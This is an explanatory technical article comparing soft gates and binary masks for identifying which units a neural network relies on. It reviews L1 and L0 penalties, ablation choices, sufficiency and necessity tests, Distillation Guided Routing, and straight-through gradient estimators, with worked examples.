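# Soft and hard gates for finding which units a neural network uses

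## What a gate is, and what soft and hard mean

A gate is a number that multiplies the output of one unit in a neural network. A gate of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a gate of 0 switches it off. Researchers fit gates to a trained network to find out which units matter when it labels an image or completes a sentence. Soft gates may take any value in a range, and researchers interpret the value as the unit's degree of importance. Hard gates are either 0 or 1. Some models also have built-in gates that determine which parts run on a given input.

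### Units, activations and the gated output

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. One popular function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit is called dead for a given input if its activation for that input is zero.

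A unit can be a single neuron or a larger part of the network, depending on the network and how much detail the researcher wants. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a unit is usually a channel, which is the map one filter produces as it scans the image. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is often an attention head, which brings information from earlier words to the current one.

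The gate entered this picture in the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wrote an extra coefficient into the formula for a unit's activation. In slightly changed notation:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\, g_i\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $f$ is the fixed function, and $g_i$ is the gate on unit $i$. Mozer and Smolensky kept $g_i$ fixed at 1 and used the slope of the network's error with respect to $g_i$ to estimate, with little computation, how much harm removing the unit would do. Later methods optimize $g_i$ itself.

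Suppose three units with activations 2, 3 and 1 feed an output through weights of 4, 1 and −1. If we leave out $f$ for simplicity, the output is 8 + 3 − 1 = 10. With gates of 1.1, 0.4 and 0 on the units, the output is still 8.8 + 1.2 + 0 = 10, although the third unit is off and the second is at less than half strength.

Some methods allow gates above 1. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) puts one gate on every channel of an image classifier and lets the values range from 0 to 10, so that amplified channels can compensate for the disturbance that gating causes. It rules out negative gates because they would flip the sign of a channel's output and make the network quite different from the one under study. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps each gate between 0 and 1, so an attention head can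 only be left alone or turned down.

### From soft gates to hard ones

The simplest way to get hard gates from soft ones is thresholding, which sets every gate above a chosen cut-off to 1 and the rest to 0. The resulting list of zeros and ones is a binary mask. In the three-unit example, the soft gates gave an output of 10. A cut-off of 0 gives the mask 1, 1, 0 and an output of 11, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives the mask 1, 0, 0 and an output of 8. Rounding upsets the balance between the soft gates, and the resulting change in output is called the rounding gap.

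| Gates | Output | Sum of gates | Nonzero gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (full network) | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1, 0.4, 0 (soft) | 10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 (cut-off 0) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 (cut-off 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The share kept is the fraction of units whose gate is not zero, here two thirds for the soft gates. Many papers instead report "sparsity", which can mean either the share kept or the share removed. Wang and colleagues report a sparsity of about 13.5 percent for the classifier VGG-16, meaning that their method selected that share of the channels. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) use 90 percent sparsity to mean that 10 percent of the neurons remain.

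Many methods are soft at one stage and hard at another. *S^3martCirc* (2026) gives every unit of a language model three coefficients that add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the unit is unimportant, that it only passes information along, and that it does some computation of its own. The masking is soft during training. Each unit gets a definite assignment only at evaluation, when it stays in if the last two probabilities together exceed the first. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also learns soft scores, but throughout training it runs the network with exactly the *k* highest-scoring attention heads switched on. Readers therefore need to know which gates were multiplying the units when a result was measured.

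### Two penalties

Setting every gate to 1 reproduces the network perfectly and reveals nothing. There is a subtler problem too, which Nam and colleagues point out: if a head has no effect on the task, training has no reason to move its gate, so a gate near 1 may belong to a head that the task needs or to one that is merely harmless. Methods that learn gates therefore add a cost for leaving units on. They minimize

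$$\text{mismatch with the desired output} \;+\; \gamma \times \text{penalty},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much a smaller penalty is worth in lost accuracy.

The L1 penalty is the sum of the gates' absolute values, which for non-negative gates is their sum. The L0 penalty is the number of gates that are not zero. The soft gates in the table have an L1 penalty of 1.5 and an L0 penalty of 2. Three gates of 0.5 would have the same L1 penalty but an L0 penalty of 3. Lowering both active gates of the mask 1, 1, 0 to 0.1 cuts the L1 penalty from 2 to 0.2 but leaves the L0 penalty at 2.

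*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) explains that an L1 penalty produces zeros by shrinking values, including large ones, while an L0 penalty does not shrink values at all. A soft gate value of 0.4 under an L1 penalty therefore reflects both the unit's usefulness and the strength of the penalty, because the optimizer can lower the penalty by turning a useful unit down as far as possible without harming the output too much.

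L0 is a more natural penalty than L1 for someone who wants a short list of units, but it is harder to use. It is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Trying every mask is also impossible in practice, since VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels and 2 to the power 4,000 is a number of more than 1,200 digits. Louizos and colleagues instead used gates that are random during training and often land on exactly 0 or 1. They penalized the expected number of nonzero gates, which does have a slope. Their method is still used. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies it to models of how materials behave, because L1 penalizes the size of parameters and does not count them.

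For hard gates, L1 and L0 are the same penalty, because the sum of a list of zeros and ones is the number of ones. The choice between them matters only when gates can take values between zero and one.

### Three choices that are not about soft and hard

Papers that use soft gates usually differ from papers that use hard gates in other ways too, so a reader can easily attribute a difference in results to the gates when something else caused it.

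One choice is whether the gates describe a single input, a class of inputs or a whole task. Wang and colleagues fit a new set of gates for each image, in thirty optimization steps, and call the resulting values the image's routing path. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) works per class. It keeps the neurons in the higher layers that contribute most to one class, and it finds them by measurement, not with learned gates. The reduced networks had 90 percent fewer neurons in those layers and still recognized 98.6 percent of their class's images, with false alarms on 11.0 percent of the others. Nam and colleagues fit one gate per attention head to a whole dataset that defines a task, such as a set of mathematics problems. *MechRL* (2026) notes that existing methods fit each mask of this kind from scratch for a single behavior, and that the mask doesn't help with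 the next one. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) arranges explanations of all kinds in a similar way, from local (one input) through semi-local (a group of similar inputs) to global (the network as a whole).

The units found for a single input can differ greatly from those found for a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the units of five language models on six tasks and took the top 10 percent for each of 1,000 inputs per task. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of those inputs. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of a single input's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the blocks of ordinary neurons in each transformer layer), but only 3.9 percent when they were individual neurons. The experiment used no learned gates, soft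 or hard, so a neuron-level comparison between per-input soft gates and a per-task binary mask would include this difference regardless of what the gates did.

Gates can be added after training or take part in it. Zhang and colleagues call methods that start from a finished network passive, and methods that change its architecture or its training active. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software library for learning masks, freezes the model's weights and optimizes only the mask, as most researchers do when they want to explain an existing model. Louizos and colleagues train gates and weights together, with one gate per neuron or per channel. The weights adapt to the gates, so the final mask describes a network that the gates helped to shape. Gates may also stay in the model permanently. In *End-To-End Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2021), the network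 has parallel paths, and each time it runs, soft gates scale the connections between them by amounts that depend on the image.

The last choice is what to put in place of a unit that is off. Multiplying by 0 writes a zero, but zero is only one option. With a replacement value $b$, the gated output becomes

$$g\,a + (1-g)\,b,$$

which is the ordinary gated output when $b$ is 0. Replacing a unit's output in this way to see what changes is ablation, and the usual replacements are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its value on some other input. In the three-unit example, switching off the unit with activation 2 lowers the output from 10 to 2 if the replacement is zero. If the unit's average is 1.5, and that is the replacement, the output is 8. If another input happens to give 2.5, the output goes up to 12.

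No replacement value is neutral. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* describes a neuron whose activation is 1.0 for every image. Forcing it to 1.0 changes nothing, so the neuron looks useless, while forcing it to −1.0 may do a lot of damage. The study chooses zero. In transformers, zero is often considered disruptive because later layers may never have received it in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining performance required keeping more components with zeros than with averages.

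Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a unit's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing occurs because the new value may also distort the rest of the network's computation, by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting other units' outputs. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences that the model must complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as a zero, 33.0 percent as much as an average and 17.7 percent as much as another input's value. By their reasoning, the extra damage from the other replacements is all spoofing. If so, much of the importance that earlier studies attributed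 to components was an effect of the replacement.

### Enough, and needed

Faithfulness is how closely the gated network reproduces the full network's output. The comparison is usually with that output even when it is wrong, so if the full network mistakes a cat for a dog, a faithful gated network does too.

A set of units can be tested for sufficiency and for necessity. The set is sufficient if the network behaves as before when every other unit is off. It is necessary if switching it off harms the network's performance. When two units carry the same information and the network needs only one of them, each may be sufficient without the other, and neither is necessary by itself. A unit that every calculation passes through is necessary, but it isn't sufficient because it can do nothing without other units.

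Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on a language model built like GPT-2 small, with 46,080 components counted. Removing a median of thirteen components, in order of their contribution, was enough to change the model's next word. A search for the smallest set that could still produce the word when everything else at that position was set to zero found a median of eight components.

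The replacement value matters much more for sufficiency than for necessity. For one set that Oskin selected by contribution, removing the set changed the prediction in 81 percent of cases when zeros replaced its values, 74 percent with averages and 75 percent with values from another input. Keeping only that set preserved the prediction in 33, 5 and 3 percent of cases, respectively. A sufficiency test replaces nearly the whole network, so the replacement values can affect the prediction in thousands of places. Oskin adds that zeros inflate the result by deleting all the components that push against the predicted word. A claim that some units are enough is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the others.

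Necessity tests also have a weakness, because removing any large set of units does some harm. Li and Subramani correct for this by also removing a random set of the same size and mix of components, and counting only the difference in harm. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a method that trains binary masks for both sufficiency and necessity. The kept part must be small and reproduce the model's behavior, and the remainder must perform badly.

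Lepori and colleagues distinguish a subnetwork, which is any subset of a model's weights or neurons, from a circuit, which is a part of the model that performs some recognizable function. Every mask picks out a subnetwork, but calling it a circuit requires further evidence, even if it passes such tests.

### The question

Researchers disagree about which kind of gate better shows what a network uses. Wang and colleagues favor soft gates because the coefficients show the relative importance of units, and thresholding them into a binary mask loses that information. Researchers who learn binary masks, such as Lepori and colleagues, want each unit to be either in or out so that they can run the resulting subnetwork with the rest ablated. Khakzar and colleagues prefer to select units by their measured contribution to the output rather than learn gates, because a gated network can produce the right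 output through neurons that were dead in the original.

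## The case for continuous coefficients

An image classifier may use the same channels for two photographs of the same kind of fish, but in different proportions. A binary mask would be identical for both, so only continuous coefficients would show the difference. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018, writing that a routing path "contains more abundant information than the binary mask". Followers and critics have since built on their method, Distillation Guided Routing.

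### How Distillation Guided Routing works

In distillation, a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to a single network. The imitator is the original network with a gate on every channel, and training changes only the gates. For a given image, let $p_i$ be the probability that the full network gives to class $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the gated network gives to it. The gates $\lambda_c$, one per channel, minimize

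$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; 0.05 \sum_c \lambda_c, \qquad \lambda_c \ge 0.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it does not use the image's true label. The second term is the L1 penalty, which has a weight of 0.05. A channel with a gate of 1 therefore adds 0.05 to the loss, which is about how much the cross-entropy rises when the network's confidence in a near-certain prediction drops from 100 to 95 percent. Keeping a gate at 1 instead of 0 lowers the total loss only if the channel preserves more than roughly five points of confidence.

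The procedure for one image is short:

1. Run the full network and record its probabilities and its top class.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Compute the slope of the objective with respect to each gate, and move all the gates a small step downhill (the learning rate is 0.1, with momentum of 0.9, so that steps in a constant direction grow).
4. Raise any gate below 0 to 0, and lower any gate above 10 to 10.
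5. If the gated network still gives the same top class, and the objective is the lowest so far, store the gates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been thirty updates, then return the stored gates. If no update preserved the top class, return 1 for every gate.

With these settings, the gated network is still identical to the full one at the first update, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Only the penalty acts, and it lowers every gate from 1 to 0.995. After that the gates begin to differ, because the imitation gets worse when some gates are lowered but not others. If a channel has no effect on the output, only the penalty acts on its gate, which reaches 0 at the 29th of the thirty updates. So if a gate is still well above 0 at the end, the cross-entropy term has counteracted the penalty.

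The choice of final gates also depends heavily on the penalty. For VGG-16, the penalty starts at about 200, with about 4,000 gates at 1, while the cross-entropy of a uniform guess among 1,000 classes is only about 7. Choosing the lowest objective therefore usually means choosing the gate values with the smallest sum that leave the top class unchanged.

Khakzar and colleagues found in 2021 that the method selects quite different neurons when the gates start at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at 1, an effect the original paper does not discuss. They then generated images that most strongly activated the network when it could use only the selected neurons. The images looked like noise after a random start, but still showed something of the original input after a start at 1. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to feathers when the gates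 started at 1, and to something irrelevant when they started at random values. Starting at 1 keeps the search close to the network as it normally runs. Khakzar and colleagues think this is why the 2018 routing paths looked meaningful, even though some of the selected neurons were dead in the original network.

### How many channels the gates keep

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. They compared it with two methods that choose channels without learning gates, one ranking channels by the size of their weights and the other by the size of their activations. Both repeatedly remove the lowest-ranked 2 percent of the remaining channels until the top predicted class changes.

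In the *Supplementary Material* to the same paper, Wang, Su and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, and on ResNet-50, a deeper one. In ResNet-50 they put gates only on the outputs of its 16 blocks of layers. No single set of weights produces those outputs, so they could not be ranked by weights. In the table, top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images whose correct class came first, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage whose correct class was among the first five.

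| Network | Method | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Full network | 70.79 | 89.99 | 100 |
| | Ranking by weights | 70.79 | 85.42 | 89.23 |
| | Ranking by activations | 70.79 | 84.85 | 88.77 |
| | Learned gates | 70.79 | 88.54 | 13.51 |
| AlexNet | Full network | 55.81 | 78.65 | 100 |
| | Ranking by weights | 55.81 | 73.68 | 93.20 |
| | Ranking by activations | 55.81 | 71.71 | 88.13 |
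| | Learned gates | 55.81 | 77.21 | 22.43 |
| ResNet-50 | Full network | 75.42 | 92.58 | 100 |
| | Ranking by activations | 75.42 | 87.32 | 72.32 |
| | Learned gates | 75.42 | 89.14 | 12.02 |

The top-1 column is the same for every method because the selection rule never stores a set of gates that changes the top class. If every set changes it, the method returns the full network. The gated network therefore gives the same top class as the full network on every image, even when that class is wrong, so perfect top-1 agreement doesn't measure how good the gates are.

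For VGG-16, the method could hardly have met that condition by often returning the full network, because the share of channels it kept varied by only 4.19 points around its mean. If that figure is a standard deviation over images, the method kept every channel for at most about two images in a thousand.

The top-5 column is more informative, since the rule doesn't constrain the classes ranked below the first. The learned gates lower top-5 accuracy by 1.45 points for VGG-16, 1.44 for AlexNet and 3.44 for ResNet-50. With 500 to 600 channels active, gated VGG-16 ranks the likely classes nearly as well as the full network does with about 4,000, which is a strong result for 2018.

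This result is weaker evidence for soft gates in particular, because the ranking methods not only use hard gates but are also crude searches. They cannot restore a channel once they remove it, and they stop at the first change of prediction, which for VGG-16 came after five or six rounds on average. The learned gates go through all thirty updates, even if the top class changes and later changes back. They also depend on the output itself, while the rankings use only the size of weights or activations. A good search over hard gates might have found masks nearly as small, but the experiment did not include one.

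### Switching off the largest gates first

Next, Wang and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the channels the gates select. They set some of the selected channels to zero in the full network, without gates, and left all the others unchanged. In one version they removed the channels with the largest gate values first, and in the other they started with the smallest.

Removing the top 1 percent of the selected channels lowered VGG-16's top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points, to about 37 percent, and its top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. That 1 percent is five or six channels, or 0.13 percent of all channels. Removing all the selected channels brought accuracy close to zero.

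It is not very surprising that removing hundreds of channels does harm, but the first result is good evidence that the largest gates belong to channels the network needs for that image. However, the experiment lacks a comparison with five or six channels picked in some other way, such as the most active ones. More recent studies tend to include such a control. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, for instance, compares its learned sets of attention heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and finds that the learned sets change the model's reports more.

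This is also the only experiment in the 2018 paper that uses the size of the coefficients to predict something about the network. If the sizes meant nothing beyond "on", removing the largest gates first would do the same damage as removing the smallest first. The paper reports severe losses from removing a small fraction of the gates in either order, but it gives figures only for the largest gates.

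### Do the coefficients reflect what is in the picture?

The rest of the 2018 evidence comes from describing each image by its list of gate values, so that two images count as similar if their lists are similar.

Wang and colleagues sorted images into clusters based on the gates of one layer at a time, using two standard algorithms. They then scored how fully each cluster was made up of a single true class and how fully each class fell into a single cluster. Both scores improved from the first of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers to the last. On two-dimensional maps of the gate values, images of the same class were already grouping together at the tenth layer. The supplementary material reports the same trend for AlexNet and ResNet-50, with sharper groups in the upper layers of the deeper networks.

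The paper's inference that the middle layers can already tell classes apart to some extent goes a little too far. The method fits the gates at every depth to reproduce the network's final class probabilities, so information about the predicted class reaches even the early gates through the training target. Gates in a middle layer could therefore separate cats from trucks even if the layer's own activations did not. The increase in class separation with depth is harder to explain this way, since the target is the same for all layers.

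Clusters within a single class are more convincing because all the images have the same label, so the label can't be what separates them. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster contained side views of the fish lying horizontally, and another contained anglers squatting with their catch. A third contained images that were hard to classify, including a rotated photograph. Bald eagles divided into close-ups of heads and single birds against a clear background, while one image of two eagles in a distant tree formed its own cluster. Wang and colleagues give two more examples in the supplement. Acoustic guitars divided into singers on stage and guitars seen from the front, and the hard cases among the car wheels included an image of a whole sports car. This suggests that clustering could help find odd or mislabeled pictures in a dataset.

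A few well-chosen classes can make any clustering look good, so Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare clusterings on 100 randomly chosen classes. They clustered the images of each class twice, once by gate values and once by some alternative. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the three largest clusters from each version and chose the version whose clusters looked more consistent. Four workers judged each class, for a total of 400 judgments.

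The first alternative was the network's own activations after its last pooling layer. Workers preferred the gates in 52 percent of cases and the activations in 22 percent, and saw no difference in 26 percent. The second was the Feedback network, an earlier method that learns a gate for every neuron, about 13 million for VGG-16. The authors averaged these gates within each channel. Workers preferred the authors' gates in 38 percent of cases and the Feedback network's in 35 percent, and saw no difference in 27 percent.

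With 400 judgments, 38 against 35 percent is 152 votes to 140, a difference that chance would often produce, so it is fair to call the result a tie. The paper mostly emphasizes that its gates do as well with about 4,000 numbers as the Feedback network does with millions, and that still holds. The 52 to 22 result is far outside chance, but it compares gates from all thirteen convolutional layers with activations from only the end of the last one. Earlier layers might better register whether a fish lies horizontally or upright, so the gates may have won because they cover more of the network. Activations from all thirteen layers would have made a closer comparison.

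The authors also used the gate values to detect images that someone had altered slightly to fool the classifier.

### One set of gates for a whole class

*Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) fits one set of gates to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes rather than to each image. For a class such as "fireboat", the gated network has to reproduce only the full network's score for that class, converted to a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty is again 0.05 times the L1 norm. Each round of training uses the class's 1,000 images and an equal number from other classes, so the gated network can't succeed by predicting "fireboat" for every image. After five rounds, the method keeps the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave fewer than half of the channels on.

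Similar classes had similar gates. Clustering the 1,000 sets of gates into 25 groups put French loaf with cheeseburger and hot dog, and beer bottle with cocktail shaker and coffee mug. Another group contained airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, which have little in common except, presumably, the sky and water around them. If so, the gates reflected a dependence on background that a list of object parts would not show.

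The paper then uses the class gates to improve heat maps, which show the pixels that matter most for a prediction. Most heat map methods work backward through the network from the class score. The paper runs six such methods on the full network and again on the network gated for the class in question. It then draws a box around the brightest region and compares it with the object's true position, where a lower error means a better box.

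| Heat map method | AlexNet, full → gated (%) | VGG-16, full → gated (%) | ResNet-50, full → gated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 46.11 → 44.80 | 48.01 → 44.21 | 49.20 → 41.64 |
| Deconv | 49.61 → 47.00 | 49.87 → 46.85 | 47.26 → 50.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | 43.05 → 42.20 | 41.66 → 40.83 | 47.52 → 40.25 |
| GradCAM | 54.13 → 51.48 | 49.21 → 46.94 | 42.63 → 45.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.01 → 42.71 | 43.05 → 41.05 | 47.60 → 41.85 |
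| SmoothGrad | 48.72 → 47.01 | 53.57 → 47.75 | 52.37 → 51.98 |

Errors fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both increases were on ResNet-50, which also had the largest decreases, so the effect on that network depends a lot on the method.

It is less clear what a better box shows about the gates. Khakzar and colleagues object to tests of this kind because a network may use features outside the object, and the test then penalizes a heat map for correctly showing them. For example, if the classifier recognizes airliners partly by the sky, a faithful heat map should highlight the sky, and the box drawn from it would be wrong. The 2019 results show that the class gates remove activity unrelated to the object, but they don't show that the network wasn't using that activity.

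### Were the coefficients ever compared with a mask?

Coefficients trivially contain more information than a mask, because the mask is computed from them. The additional information matters only if it describes the network and not just the fitting procedure. For instance, an intermediate value may mean only that the penalty had not finished lowering the gate after thirty updates.

A simple, direct test would be to set every nonzero fitted gate to 1 and repeat the experiments. If the clusters become worse, or workers stop preferring them, the sizes of the gates carried information about the image. Neither the 2018 paper, its supplement, nor the 2019 paper includes this test. All the clustering and human judgments used the unmodified coefficients, and a mask over 4,000 channels has easily enough capacity to distinguish 1,000 classes by itself. The share of channels kept depends only on the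 mask. Even the 2018 paper's overview figure shows the routing paths as rows of zeros and ones.

The definitions in this line of work also fit a binary mask better than they fit continuous coefficients. *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2020), which covers gates for single images and for classes, defines a critical subnetwork as a group of channels whose removal would severely harm performance, so a channel is either in the group or not. Khakzar and colleagues describe Distillation Guided Routing as a relaxed version of a search for the best binary mask. On that reading, the gates are soft so that gradient descent can adjust them gradually, and their exact values are a by-product.

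*DRNet* (2019), by another group, came closest to running the missing test, although it was designed for something else. The method, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs only part of a classifier when the user cares about a few classes, such as cats and dogs. It uses the 2018 recipe unchanged, including the starting value, number of updates, penalty and limits. *DRNet* averages the gates of 100 images per class, takes the larger of the two classes' averages for each channel, and thresholds the result. The network then runs with a binary mask and no coefficients.

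With the masks, the networks lost little accuracy while using only some of their channels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, VGG-16 distinguished planes from trucks with 98.85 percent accuracy using 33 percent of its channels, compared with 99.00 percent using all of them. For cats and dogs, it needed 40 percent of the channels, and accuracy fell from 92.85 to 92.20 percent. On 200 random pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average with 48.6 percent of the channels on. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, needed more channels and lost slightly more accuracy.

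So a network can still do these tasks with rounded gates. This does not settle whether soft gates would work better, because the study never runs the same network with the averaged soft gates, and telling two known classes apart is much easier than choosing among 1,000. The threshold was also extremely low. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.006, so a channel would stay on even if its gate were 0.6 for one of the 100 images and 0 for the rest. The mask is therefore close to a list of every channel that any of the images used noticeably, which explains why it keeps so many.

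On ImageNet, the masks kept more than 90 percent of VGG-16's channels, and average accuracy on pairs of classes rose by 14.29 points. This improvement is useful if the goal is correct answers, but the masks fail the standard of faithfulness because the masked network no longer behaves like the full one.

*DRNet* also measures how alike two classes are by which channels have nonzero averaged gates for both, ignoring the sizes of those gates. In a small network for handwritten digits, the 6 shared many channels with the 9, and the 9 with the 7, while the 1 was unlike every other digit. Some of the semantic structure that Wang and colleagues found in coefficients therefore survives when only the mask is left. Ten digits are a modest test, and finer distinctions, such as between a fish on its side and a fish in an angler's hands, may well need the coefficients, but none of these studies checked.

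### Soft gates in the backward pass

A more recent argument for soft gates does compare them with hard ones in the same network. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) starts from the fact that ReLU is itself a hard gate. It multiplies a neuron's sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it isn't, so barely active and strongly active neurons both have a gate of 1.

The choice between hard and soft gates matters when researchers compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient adds up contributions from every path through the network, where a path is a chain of one neuron per layer. Each path's contribution is multiplied by all the gates along it. Suppose one path runs through three strongly active neurons and another through three weakly active ones. With hard gates, both products are 1. If soft gates gave the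 strong neurons 0.9 and the weak ones 0.5, the products would be about 0.73 and 0.13, so the weak path would contribute little to the gradient.

Satkiewicz leaves the network's forward pass unchanged and uses soft gates only in the backward pass, when computing the gradient. Each gate's value depends on how strongly its neuron is excited, so the gates don't have to be learned. In three classifiers trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, ordinary gradients look like noise, while the softened gradients show recognizable parts of the image. Changing an image for five steps along the softened gradient for any chosen class adds visible features of that class. Satkiewicz concludes that hard gates obscure structure that the networks have learned.

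This compares soft and hard gates more cleanly than anything in the 2018 and 2019 papers, because only the gates differ. But the softened gradient is no longer the true gradient of the network, so showing that it describes what the network does takes a further argument. Satkiewicz offers one, based on the hypothesis that the on/off patterns of neurons largely settle during training, and calls the formal part "preliminary and partly speculative". The rest of the evidence is mainly how the pictures look. Khakzar and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about judging by looks. Guided backpropagation and Deconv, two of the methods in the table above, also produce maps that people find easy to interpret, but they produce the same maps when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

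Some recent work on language models keeps the L1 penalty from this tradition but not the continuous coefficients. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) searches for the attention heads and neurons whose removal changes a model's answer to a question without stopping it from doing the task. It multiplies each head and neuron by 0 or 1, and it uses separate L1 penalties for heads and neurons because the neurons are about a hundred times as numerous and would otherwise dominate the total penalty.

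## The case for binary masks

Multiplying a unit's output by 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by 0.4, so a network with soft gates is slightly different from the trained network. A binary mask deletes some units and leaves every surviving weight unchanged, so the remaining network is part of the original. Researchers can run that part alone, count its units, compare it with the part that another task needs, or remove it and see what the rest can still do.

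Soft gates don't determine which units to run, count or remove. In the three-unit example, they selected either one unit or two, depending on the cut-off.

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) apply binary masks to a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward a chosen species, such as crabs or octopuses. They trained one mask over the weights for each species. With all other weights set to zero, each subnetwork steered about as well as the full network. Only about 1.5 percent of the weights distinguished one task from another, and about 85 percent of those carried the input that specifies the species, so the network apparently handles the rest of the job in much the same way for every target. However, the masks removed only a third of the weights, so the shared part may include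 many that are harmless but unnecessary.

A subnetwork can perform a task well even if the full network doesn't rely on it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) describes earlier work on "supermasks", which are binary masks that make a network with random, untrained weights perform well. The random network wasn't using those subnetworks, so the ability must have come from the search for the mask. Training the mask for faithfulness instead of correct answers reduces this risk, and a necessity test on the full network can check for it.

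### A step function has no slope

Hard gates pose the same problem for gradient descent as the L0 penalty. A hard gate is a step function of an underlying score, equal to 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Moving the score slightly almost never changes the gate, so the slope of the loss with respect to the score is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the gate jumps and the slope is undefined.

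Making the gate random helps. Let the gate $h$ be 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$ and 0 otherwise, where $a$ is the score and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each gate is still hard, but the average loss now changes smoothly with $a$. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, derive its slope:

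$$\sigma(a)\,\big(1-\sigma(a)\big)\,\big[L(1)-L(0)\big]$$

Here $L(1)$ is the loss with the gate on and $L(0)$ is the loss with it off. Computing both for every gate would take too many runs in a network with thousands of gates. Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimate $(h-\sigma(a))\,L$, which needs only one run, is correct on average, but it is very noisy.

The three-unit example shows how noisy the one-run estimate is. If the first and third gates stay at 1.1 and 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and 10, then the second gate $g$ gives a loss of $(3g-1.2)^2$. This is 1.44 when the gate is off and 3.24 when it is on. If the gate is on half the time, the true slope is 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, but the one-run estimate is either 1.62 or −0.72. The noise is much worse when thousands of gates switch at once, and most researchers accept some bias to avoid it.

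### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the hard gate in the forward pass and ignores the step in the backward pass. Bengio and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, write it as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

A common variant multiplies the right-hand side by the slope of the sigmoid. Current code often implements that variant in one line:

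$$m = \text{hard}(s) + s - \text{stopgrad}(s), \qquad s = \sigma(a)$$

The function "hard" returns 0 or 1, and "stopgrad" tells the software to treat its argument as a constant in the backward pass. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so the network runs with a gate of exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a nonzero gradient.

The estimator is biased because it uses the effect of a small change in the gate, but a hard gate can only jump between 0 and 1. In the example, the best hard choice is off, which gives a loss of 1.44, compared with 3.24 for on. But the slope of $(3g-1.2)^2$ is −7.2 at 0, which pushes the gate up, and 10.8 at 1, which pushes it down. If the gate is on with probability $p$, the average slope is $18(p-0.4)$. Training therefore settles at $p = 0.4$, which is the best value for a soft gate, instead of at 0. With a fixed threshold instead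 of random sampling, the gate would keep flipping on and off.

Bengio and colleagues call the estimator "clearly" biased but add that its sign is right for a single layer. In the example, however, the average has the wrong sign below $p = 0.4$. The sign is reliable if the loss only rises, or only falls, as the gate goes from 0 to 1.

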